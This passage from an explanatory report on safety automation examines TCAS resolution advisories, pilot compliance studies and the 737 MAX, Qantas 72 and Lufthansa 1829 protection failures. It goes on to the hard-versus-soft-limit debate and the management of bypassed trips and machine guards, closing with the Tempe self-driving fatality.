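The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against a TCAS instruction to climb. The BFU also found that the TCAS rules issued by international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* explains that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently.

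International guidance had been clear since August 1997, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, sent its member states training objectives for pilots. If an RA and a controller's instruction conflicted, the pilot "should follow the RA". But this was a training objective attached to a letter, which is a weak way to set a rule that pilots must use to resolve a disagreement in the cockpit within seconds.

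The Japanese commission identified the same gap and recommended that ICAO amend its operating procedures to explicitly require compliance with RAs and describe the danger of manoeuvring against them. The commission adopted its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen.

### The present rule and its exceptions

The amended procedures took effect in 2003, according to an ICAO conference paper. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, makes the same duties law.

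Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. This rule would not have prevented the controller's second call to the Tupolev, which came before anyone had reported an RA. In such a case, safety depends on the pilot's duty to disregard the controller's instruction.

A pilot may depart from an RA if following it would endanger the aircraft, so stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence. *Use of TCAS*, from ICAO's safety group for the Americas (RASG-PA), stresses this order below 2,500 feet above the ground, where descending to avoid another aircraft could mean hitting a hill. TCAS stops issuing descend RAs below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and all RAs below about 1,000 feet.

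These exceptions can leave one aircraft without an RA. The UK government's *RA3235*, a rule for military controllers, notes that a terrain warning to climb suppresses RAs in the aircraft that receives it, although the other aircraft may still get one. EUROCONTROL also says that false terrain warnings caused by spoofed satellite navigation signals can suppress an RA.

The stall exception requires a stall warning, so a fear of stalling like the 747 captain's is not enough. Just after Überlingen, EUROCONTROL advised that a pilot who gets an RA to climb at the top of the aircraft's altitude range should climb at least a little and should not descend, FlightGlobal reported.

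### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured compliance using twelve months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Transponders report RAs to the ground, so the study could identify 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds. It compared each aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the RA with the speed the RA required, excluding one type of RA for which the data did not give the required speed. By this measure, pilots followed 38 per cent of RAs and went the opposite way in 34 per cent.

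The second figure is mostly a result of the counting method, so it does not mean that a third of pilots do what the Tupolev's crew did. About two-thirds of the RAs told pilots to level off. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when it gets a level-off RA, a pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and then slows the climb at the standard rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute 8 seconds after the RA. The first method can class this pilot as going the opposite way, even though the response was correct.

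Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which allows for reaction time and the aircraft's starting speed.

| Response after 8 seconds | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

After 12 seconds, compliance is about 55 per cent by both methods. Public discussion has sometimes mixed up the two counts. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), quotes the 38 and 34 per cent figures and calls the trend alarming. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews fail to follow more than 40 per cent of RAs correctly, which is closer to the second method's result.

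The second method is fairer, but it still shows poor compliance with RAs to climb or descend, where compliance matters most. Pilots followed just under a third of them. Of the 38 aircraft that were flying level when they got one, as both were at Überlingen, only two followed it and 24 did not respond at all. Radar updates every four seconds, so some responses may have been misjudged, but probably too few to change the overall result.

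In the closest encounters, aircraft that followed an RA to climb or descend passed an average of about 460 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with about 280 feet for those that did not respond. These averages cover only 7 and 26 cases, respectively. One aircraft that had not responded properly came within 24 feet of the other's altitude, though the two were up to a nautical mile apart horizontally.

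The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. However, compliance was also poor above 29,000 feet, where pilots followed only 4 of 28 RAs to climb by the first method. This is evidence against the popular explanation that pilots flying low ignore RAs because they can see the other aircraft.

Some RAs probably look unnecessary to pilots. When an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is cruising 1,000 feet above that altitude, TCAS assumes the climb will continue and predicts a collision, while the pilot knows that the climb will soon end. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots delay levelling off until they reach the assigned altitude. By the argument for leaving safety systems alone, the delay isn't worth the risk, because levelling off a little early has almost no downside.

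Pilots also tend to stick with their first response. Of 35 pilots who had not responded to an RA to climb within 8 seconds, none had begun to climb 4 seconds later, although in 13 cases the RA had ended by then. At Yaizu and Überlingen, the controller's instruction came a few seconds before the RA, so the crews had already begun to descend when they heard the RA.

### Automatic manoeuvres and ACAS X

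The usual procedure is to switch off the autopilot and fly the RA by hand, according to *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Airbus offers a system that lets the autopilot fly the RA instead, so the aircraft complies unless the pilots disconnect the autopilot. In simulations by SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, automatic responses that began within 4 seconds brought significant safety benefits, whatever share of other pilots complied with their RAs.

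An automatic response would have left no time for the exchange in the Tupolev's cockpit. It would also follow a mistaken RA just as promptly, so it makes the accuracy of RAs more important. A second Airbus function reduces unnecessary RAs by slowing an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned altitude with another aircraft close by.

TCAS chooses advisories by applying fixed rules to a projected path. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers modelled the many ways in which two aircraft might move and calculated in advance the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation. A collision carries an enormous penalty, and an unnecessary alert a small one. In flight, the system looks up the penalties for the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest. Operators therefore don't have to make this comparison themselves under pressure.

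The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, became an international standard in November 2022, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. A European Commission regulation (2025) lets airlines use it instead of the current version of TCAS. EUROCONTROL also describes ACAS Xu, a version for drones that can order turns as well as climbs and descents, and can respond automatically. As of April 2025, ACAS Xu was not approved for European airspace.

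### When the pilot can see the other aircraft

Pilots can see aircraft that TCAS cannot detect, such as one whose transponder is off. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet flying in opposite directions at the same altitude collided over Brazil after the business jet's transponder had stopped working. All 154 people on the Boeing died. Such cases are the best argument for letting pilots overrule TCAS, but they do not conflict with the rule that pilots should follow a resolution advisory (RA). A pilot who sees an aircraft that TCAS has missed has no RA to disobey and may avoid it in any way that works.

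The conflict arises when a pilot sees an aircraft and thinks the RA is wrong. At Yaizu, the 747's captain had been watching the DC-10 in daylight since it was about 40 nautical miles away, and judged that it was flying level. It was actually descending, and from 15:54:54 his TCAS display showed a downward arrow for it. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's commander announced 13 seconds before the controller called that he could see the other aircraft, and the navigator later predicted that it would pass beneath them. ICAO warns in its procedures that what a pilot sees may mislead, especially at night, and that the aircraft in view may not be the one that caused the RA.

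Even a pilot who judges the other aircraft's position perfectly cannot see what its crew is about to do. If that crew has received an RA to descend, their aircraft may still look level for several seconds. The pilot's own RA to climb already takes the other aircraft's expected descent into account.

This argument is limited because both aircraft got RAs in only 16 per cent of the encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski studied. In the rest there was no second RA to contradict, and a pilot approaching an airport in clear weather might correctly identify a light aircraft and pass it safely by eye. Following an RA to climb would mean abandoning the landing and trying again, which is a nuisance but much less serious than misidentifying the aircraft in view. ACAS Xo, an addition to ACAS Xa, makes better use of the pilot's eyesight. It has modes that prevent unwanted alerts when a crew is keeping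 clear of another aircraft by sight or landing on parallel runways, so the crew makes the exception beforehand, while there is time to check.

The strongest evidence for letting pilots act on what they see comes from the last seconds at Yaizu, when the DC-10's pilot pulled up against the RA and the aircraft missed each other. By then the 747's descent had already made the coordinated plan unworkable, and the DC-10's RA was still to descend. TCAS version 7.1, compulsory for large aircraft in Europe since December 2015, is better at recognising when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending and reversing the RA, so pilots have less reason to reverse it by eye.

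## Protective automation that acts on false data

A TCAS advisory has no effect until a pilot follows it, but other protective functions on airliners move the controls themselves. Between 2008 and 2019, false readings from a sensor or data unit caused such functions to push down the noses of four aircraft. Two crashed, killing 346 people. The automation had created the danger, so the pilots were right to try to override it.

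In all four cases the false reading was of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Vanes on the sides of the fuselage measure this angle by swivelling with the airflow. A wing produces more lift as the angle grows, until the smooth flow over it breaks up and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall, but if the reading is wrong, it sends an aircraft that was flying normally toward the ground.

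### MCAS and the cut-out switches

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS as first delivered. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully in and the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. A reading from one vane was enough. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

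Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabiliser nose-down by up to 0.6 degrees. When it extended the function to low speeds in 2016, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half the stabiliser's full travel in that direction. The limit applied to each activation, so after a pilot intervened, MCAS could add another 2.5 degrees.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off in a 737 MAX whose left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for the whole flight, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were in, MCAS began lowering the nose. After this happened several times, the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's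 motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the pilots trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention his reporting the trim problem or his use of the switches.

The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft with the same fault. Over about six minutes they used their trim switches to counter more than 20 automatic nose-down movements, but they did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Overriding MCAS was easy and worked every time they did it fully, but MCAS activated again five seconds later. Only the cut-out switches would have stopped MCAS for good, and the checklist that called for them was written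 for a "runaway" stabiliser. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous movement as a runaway, but the movement this crew faced kept stopping and starting.

Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms and told pilots to set the cut-out switches to cut-out and leave them there for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same fault shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. They discussed the switches, and the recorded data are consistent with the crew having used them. But MCAS had already moved the stabiliser, and the captain had not fully reversed the movement, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level.

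The switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, which they needed to reverse the nose-down trim. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim, whereas on the MAX either switch cut off both. The crew could then trim only with the hand wheel, which is very hard to turn at high speed. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the crew had probably turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again, and the crash killed all 157 people aboard.

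### The response that Boeing assumed

An aircraft maker rates how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation at full strength as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Under US rules no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, so the lower rating made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one vane.

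The rating relied on assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed. One was that the pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. Engineers expected this response within about four seconds. The stabiliser moved at roughly a quarter of a degree per second, so a pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have to undo about 1 degree of movement, and one who took ten seconds would have to undo the full 2.5 degrees.

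In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. The accident crews were no quicker. The first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian one. The Ethiopian captain began to correct it about 3 seconds after it stopped, or 12 seconds after it began.

The tests behind the rating were easier than the real event. Boeing's engineers made a simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, without simulating the false reading that would cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but the column did not shake and the instruments did not disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. The assumption that pilots would respond quickly justified using one vane, but when that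 vane failed, it set off the alerts that made a quick response unlikely.

The crew of 28 October found the right switches, which supports the view that trained pilots could handle the fault. But they had an extra person in the cockpit, and the system activated several times before they worked out what to do. Two of the three crews who met the fault crashed, so a safety case that depended on every crew succeeding was wrong.

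### What Boeing changed

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from the two vanes and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts once per episode of high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column alone.

Comparing two vanes can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the new software has to disable MCAS when they disagree. This is a good tradeoff because losing MCAS makes the aircraft somewhat harder to handle at angles of attack that airline pilots seldom reach, while a false activation close to the ground can destroy the aircraft. The risks are reversed for emergency cooling, where failing to activate is more dangerous than activating falsely.

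Boeing has since developed a calculated angle of attack to compare with the vane readings. The FAA (2025) described the proposal as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", along with a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Both came with the 737 MAX 10, which the agency certified on 20 October 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly built MAX aircraft must have them from October 2027 and the whole fleet by October 2029. Until an aircraft is upgraded, its pilots must respond to an angle-of-attack fault by working through what a Boeing test pilot calls "an extensive checklist" (Boeing, *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload*, 2026), and they have no simple way to silence a false stall warning.

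### Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 has the redundancy that MCAS lacked, because three separate units supply air data to its flight-control computers, which compare the data. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of the units began to send occasional, wildly wrong values. The autopilot disconnected, and contradictory stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly.

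The captain noticed that his speed and altitude displays were fluctuating while the first officer's and the standby instruments were steady, and he flew by the steady ones. But he received no message that the flight-control computers were still using the faulty unit. Two minutes after the first bad value, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds.

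The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigators, traced the command to a gap in the software. The computers normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack readings. If either differed sharply from the other two, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single bad value, but if a second one arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers used it, and two protective functions together commanded the nose down.

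The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt up to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder plunge followed less than three minutes later. The crew then saw a message that the protections were lost, which made the flight safer because the protections had been acting on false data. They landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

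The ATSB found no other case of the fault in over 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and its sister, the A340, a rate of about 0.36 per 10 million hours. Certification rules allow one per 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure. The data units failed in the same way on two other occasions, one of them on the same aircraft in 2006, without causing a dive. Airbus gave crews a procedure for dealing with a faulty unit and later rewrote the software. The captain already suspected the unit, so with such a procedure he could have switched it off in the two minutes before the first dive.

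### Lufthansa flight 1829

Comparing three sensors works only if most of them are right. On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people aboard. Eight minutes after take-off, as it climbed through about 19,500 feet, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in position. Because those two agreed with each other, the computers later rejected the third vane, the only one still working.

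The frozen value was about 4.5 degrees, which was accurate when the vanes froze. It became dangerous because the A321's two angle-of-attack thresholds fall as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. Above the lower threshold, Alpha Prot, the stall protection takes over and the pilot's sidestick switches to commanding an angle of attack. This ranges from Alpha Prot with the stick released to a maximum of Alpha Max, the upper threshold, with the stick fully back.

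As the aircraft accelerated in the climb, Alpha Prot fell to 4.2 degrees and Alpha Max to 5.8. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection immediately lowered the nose to bring the angle-of-attack reading down from 4.5 degrees to 4.2. This could not work because the reading was frozen. The co-pilot pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the commander took over, pulled the stick fully back, and levelled off at 27,000 feet.

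According to the BFU (2015) interim report, holding that height took about two-thirds of full back stick. The nose stays steady only when the angle the pilot requests equals the frozen 4.5 degrees. If the request rises evenly with the stick and the two thresholds were still 1.6 degrees apart, two-thirds of full stick puts Alpha Prot at about 3.4 degrees and Alpha Max at about 5.0. If both had fallen by only another half a degree or so, Alpha Max would have been below 4.5, and even full back stick could not have kept the nose up. Airbus warned operators of this possibility the following month.

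The pilots confirmed their airspeed from tables of engine power and nose attitude, then searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted. They exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who suggested early on that they switch off the third data unit, which was connected to the good vane, if necessary. The crew tried this, saw no change, and turned the unit back on. The technicians then worked out that the first two vanes might have frozen, and at 08:59, about 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the second unit. The computers had already rejected the third unit, so they now had too little data to run the stall protection, and it shut off. The stick returned to normal and the autopilot worked again.

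In December Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units if this happened, and the European regulator made the procedure compulsory the next day. The regulator later ordered airlines to replace certain vanes (EASA, 2015). The BFU had found no damage or contamination in the vanes that would explain why they froze.

### Hard limits and soft limits

The A321's stall protection is a hard limit, which the pilot cannot exceed. Airbus uses such limits on its fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, these limits prevent a stall, too much speed, too steep a bank or a load above 2.5 g. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the 777, have soft limits. The controls grow heavier and warnings sound, but a pilot who keeps pulling can stall or overstress the aircraft. The 737 MAX has neither kind of limit, since its controls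 are mostly conventional and MCAS was an addition to the trim system.

*Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999) argued for soft limits on behalf of the Air Line Pilots Association, an American union. Rogers's main argument is that a hard limit assumes the designer has foreseen every situation. His example is an A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993 and skimmed over the water. Too little weight pressed on the wheels for the computers to register a landing, so they locked out the reverse thrust the pilots needed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The paper, written fifteen years before the Lufthansa flight, also mentions a lightning strike that welded both angle-of-attack vanes in place.

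The best-known evidence is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Aviation Today (1999) recounts that its crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover. The aircraft reached about 5 g and landed with a damaged tail, and everyone aboard survived. Rogers also calculates that aircraft have strength to spare. An A320 designed for 2.5 g at 169,750 pounds can carry a load of about 424,000 pounds, or 637,000 with the required 50 per cent safety margin, which would allow 4.9 g at a landing weight of 130,000 pounds. That figure is generous, because parts such as the engine mountings carry the same weight however much fuel the aircraft has burned. The 747 got into trouble when it rolled over after an engine lost power, and a limit on bank angle, hard or soft, might have prevented the roll.

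The argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot fly right up to the limit without having to judge where it is. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, while its crew was trying to climb away. The accident report estimated that if they had held the best possible angle of attack throughout, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point where it hit. Holding that angle by hand is difficult, but an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the hard limit will stop the angle from going too high.

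Rogers's committee compared hard and soft limits by flying escapes from imaginary terrain in an Airbus A330, which has hard limits, and a Boeing 777, which has soft ones. Soft limits gave no clear advantage in performance, and pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the A330. The committee still preferred soft limits, but said this was a subjective judgement about situations nobody had foreseen. The tests used accurate data, the condition in which hard limits work best.

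Accident statistics also do not show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus (2023) reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents in the newest generation of airliners, which have protections of this kind. That generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the figure supports having limits of either kind, though newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an American industry safety plan, likewise asks makers of new aircraft to include either kind.

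The choice between hard and soft limits therefore depends on how often the data are false and how easily a pilot can escape the limit when they are. With good data, a hard limit performs at least as well as a soft one and leaves the pilot less to do. With bad data, a soft limit becomes a nuisance, but a hard one may prevent the crew from controlling the aircraft. Rogers's committee suggested combining the two approaches by adding a switch that quickly cancels a hard limit. The 777 already had a guarded switch that disconnects its main flight computers. Airbus had no equivalent, and its 2014 instruction to turn off two data units is in effect an improvised substitute.

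### What a function needs before pilots can leave it alone

Operators who are told to leave a function alone can't correct it, so its design must guard against false activations. The more harm a false activation can do, the stronger the safeguards must be. The pressure vessel's trip relies on one sensor, with no others to check it against, but its operator should still leave it alone because a false trip only ruins a batch. A function that can fly an aircraft into the ground must meet a much higher standard.

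First, false activations have to be rare, which requires independent sensors and a vote among them, as in reactor protection. The software should also reject readings that make no sense. The Ethiopian aircraft's left vane read 74.5 degrees just after take-off, far beyond any angle at which an airliner can climb.

The computers have to be independent as well. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 in cruise pitched down for four or five seconds, probably during a switch from one flight-control computer to another, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports 22 minor injuries. Airbus suggested that solar radiation had corrupted the computer's data. According to the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, no solar particle storm was under way, and most experts think a cosmic ray is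 more likely. Either would affect the computer itself, so a vote among sensors would not protect against it.

Some false activations will still happen, so they have to be survivable. The function's authority must be limited enough that a pilot using the ordinary controls can hold the aircraft against everything the function can do. Limiting each activation is not enough, because the pilot must also be able to counter repeated activations.

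The crew must also be able to tell that the function is acting. Shortly before the MAX 10's approval, the FAA accepted a software fault that could disable an automatic navigation function. AVweb's *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* reports that the FAA did so because pilots kept full control and the indications were "clear and unambiguous". The original MCAS would have failed both conditions. Finally, the crew needs a known way to switch the function off without also disabling what they need to recover.

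| Requirement | MCAS as first delivered | Qantas A330, 2008 | Lufthansa A321, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | No. One vane was enough | Yes. Only one of three units failed | Only in part. Two of three vanes froze together |
| Voting | No | Yes, with a gap in the software | Yes, but the wrong majority won |
| Limited authority | No. Each activation could add to the last | Partly. The order lasted under 2 seconds but injured 119 people | No. The stick could hold level flight, but with little margin |
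| Clear indication that it is acting | No | No. Dozens of alerts, none about the protection | Partly. The speed display looked wrong, with no message to explain it |
| Known way to switch it off | Partly. The switches also removed electric trim | No. The procedure came afterwards | No. A way existed, but it took 55 minutes to find |

The Airbus functions did much better than MCAS on the first two requirements, for preventing false activations, and everyone on those two flights survived. All three designs did badly on the last two requirements. In each case, a switch within reach would have stopped the problem, but at least one crew did not connect it with what the aircraft was doing.

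Switching off a protection can also be dangerous. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The computers rejected the speed data and withdrew the stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people aboard died. The NTSB compares the confusing alerts in that cockpit to those on the MAX. A protection can also be missing without the crew knowing. Near Perpignan in 2008, an A320 crew slowed down to check the low-speed protection, unaware that two sensor vanes had frozen. The protection did not act, and all seven people aboard died. The Flight Safety Foundation traced the freezing to water left in the sensors by a rinse three days earlier.

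Pilots therefore need a narrow, written condition for switching a protection off, much like the stopping conditions for emergency cooling. The condition Airbus issued after the Lufthansa flight is that the nose keeps going down while the pilot holds the stick back, which a pilot can feel without diagnosing a sensor. Stall protection that is working correctly also lowers the nose against the pilot's pull, so the crew must know that the aircraft is flying fast enough before acting. The Lufthansa pilots had established this from their tables of power and attitude before they switched anything off.

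## Operating with a safety system bypassed or out of service

An airline crew that switches off a faulty protection has to manage without it only until they land. A chemical plant may run for days with a safety system switched off while technicians test and repair it, because stopping and restarting the whole plant each time is also dangerous. Railways, too, keep trains moving after protective equipment has failed. Engineers use the term "degraded operation" for running under substitute rules after a safety system has failed or been switched off.

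### How a process plant manages a bypass

The main international standard for trips in refineries and chemical plants is IEC 61511, which the International Electrotechnical Commission revised in 2016. Under this standard, a plant may keep running with a trip bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures, called compensating measures, will reduce the risk enough in the meantime.

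Suppose the sensor for the pressure vessel's trip starts to drift halfway through a batch, and a technician needs to bypass the trip for three hours to replace the sensor.

Someone designated by the company must authorise the bypass. Many companies let the shift supervisor approve a bypass that will end within the shift, and send longer ones to a manager and a safety engineer. An operator who wants to finish the batch should not be the only person to agree. A key lock or password on the bypass switch stops people from skipping approval.

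The lamp on the vessel's panel shows that the trip is off but not why or for how long, so the supervisor writes the reason, the start time and the deadline in a log. The log matters most at shift change, when people who did not hear the discussion about the bypass take over the vessel.

The plant must also set a maximum time for the bypass. If the limit is four hours and the new sensor is also faulty, the supervisor has to seek new approval or shut the vessel down. A timer can sound an alarm at the deadline or end the bypass automatically. Many plants prefer the alarm because, if the bypass ended while the sensor was still disconnected, the trip would cut the heat.

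Something has to replace the missing protection. For the vessel, a second operator could watch an independent gauge and cut the heat at 12 bar. This person would need to have no other job during those three hours, and would need a separate isolating switch in the heater's cable. The red button would probably do nothing, because it acts through the heater's own switch, which the bypass key holds closed. A better design would bypass only the sensor and leave the button working.

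If the vessel had three voting sensors, the technician could set the faulty one to report danger, as reactor technicians do during tests, and the trip would keep working during the repair. Setting the trip to ignore the faulty sensor would be a mistake, because both of the others would then have to report danger before the trip cut the heat.

Finally, the technician restores the trip. The new sensor may have a loose wire or the wrong setting, so as well as turning the key back, the technician feeds the sensor a test pressure of 13 bar and checks that the trip responds. Ideally the test includes the heater's switch, but that has to wait until the batch is finished. A second person confirms that the key is back, and the supervisor closes the entry in the log.

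### The arithmetic of a bypass

A bypass raises the risk even if everyone follows the procedure. Suppose the vessel's trip fails on 1 in every 100 occasions when it is needed, and the plant bypasses it for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. If the trip is needed 10,000 times, at random, 9,900 of those occasions come while it is in service, and it fails on 99 of them. The other 100 come during a bypass, and it fails on all of them. That makes 199 failures, compared with 100 if the trip were never bypassed, so the bypass roughly doubles the risk.

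In general, let b be the share of the year spent in bypass, p the chance that the trip fails when in service, and s the chance that the substitute fails. The overall chance of failure is

(1 − b) × p + b × s.

| Trip fails in service | Overall, with 88 hours of bypass and no substitute | Overall, with a substitute that fails 1 time in 10 | Yearly bypass that doubles the risk, with no substitute |
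|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.99% | 1.09% | 88 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.10% | 0.20% | 8.8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01% | 0.11% | 53 minutes |

The more reliable a trip is, the less time it can be bypassed before much of its benefit is lost. With 88 hours of bypass and no substitute, making the trip a hundred times as reliable only halves the risk. Even a fairly poor substitute, such as a person who misses one danger in ten, removes most of the risk added by the bypass.

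The yearly average also understates the risk during the 88 hours of bypass, when the vessel is 100 times as likely as usual to be unprotected if a danger arises.

Dangers are often more likely during a bypass, because plants tend to bypass trips during start-up, when temperatures and levels are far from normal and mistakes are more common. If a trip is bypassed for 88 hours a year and a danger is ten times as likely per hour during the bypass, about 9 per cent of all dangers fall within those hours. The trip then fails about 1 time in 10 when it is needed, instead of 1 in 100.

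### An interlock bypassed at start-up

The explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, happened during a start-up of this kind. On the night of 28 August 2008, workers were restarting a unit that made the insecticide methomyl. The company had just replaced the unit's control system and one of its pressure vessels, the residue treater. The treater destroyed leftover methomyl by heating it in solvent so that it broke down a little at a time.

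Operators had to fill the treater with clean solvent and heat it to a minimum temperature before adding methomyl. Safety interlocks, devices that block an action until certain conditions are met, were meant to keep methomyl out until then. The operators bypassed the interlocks and fed methomyl into the treater without properly filling or heating it. The methomyl built up, then decomposed in a runaway reaction that burst the treater. Two workers died, and the authorities told about 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

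The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2011 that the treater's heater had long had trouble reaching the required temperature, and that operators had become used to bypassing the interlocks to get the unit running. The crew was also new to the control system, and the unit's equipment checks were incomplete.

The written start-up procedure could have substituted for the interlocks, because it called for the same filling and heating that they enforced. But the crew had departed from the procedure too, for the same reason, so no independent protection remained. A better heater would have been the cheaper remedy, because the existing one could not meet the interlock's condition and the crew could not start the unit without bypassing the interlock.

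### Why people defeat machine guards

The crew at Institute had a bypass available, but on factory machines people often improvise one. For example, a metalworking lathe may have a door with a switch that stops the spindle when the door opens. An operator who wants to watch the cutting tool can tape a spare magnet or key into the switch, so the machine runs as if the door were shut.

In a survey of metalworking published in 2006, the German accident insurers' federation estimated that people had bypassed about 37 per cent of protective devices, either permanently or for certain tasks. It linked about a quarter of machine accidents to this tampering. These estimates come from a questionnaire, so they are less reliable than an inspection of the machines would be. People usually had practical reasons, such as working faster, seeing the workpiece better, or setting up the machine and clearing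 faults when the guards made this awkward or impossible.

If a magnet stays taped into a guard's switch all year, b in the formula is 1, and how well the engineers designed the switch no longer matters. No one has approved the bypass, set a time limit for it or told the next shift.

The reasons people give for bypassing guards suggest a problem with the machine's design, though punishing operators may stop some of it. The international standard for guard interlocks, ISO 14119, includes a method for assessing the incentive to defeat a guard. The designer goes through each task, such as setting up or cleaning, and asks whether it would be easier or faster with the guard out of action. If so, the designer can provide a legitimate way to do it. On many machines, a key switch lets the spindle turn with the door open, but only slowly and only while the operator holds down a button. This is also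 a bypass, but the low speed and the button replace the protection of the closed door.

### Emergency braking at Tempe

Uber made a similar trade in its self-driving test cars, but with a much weaker substitute. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. That software did not brake hard in an emergency either, because the company wanted to avoid erratic behaviour after false detections. Uber relied on the test driver to step in.

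According to the NTSB, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it. The software then delayed braking for another second without warning the driver, who had been looking at a phone. Even an attentive driver would have had to notice the danger unaided at night and realise that the car was not going to brake.

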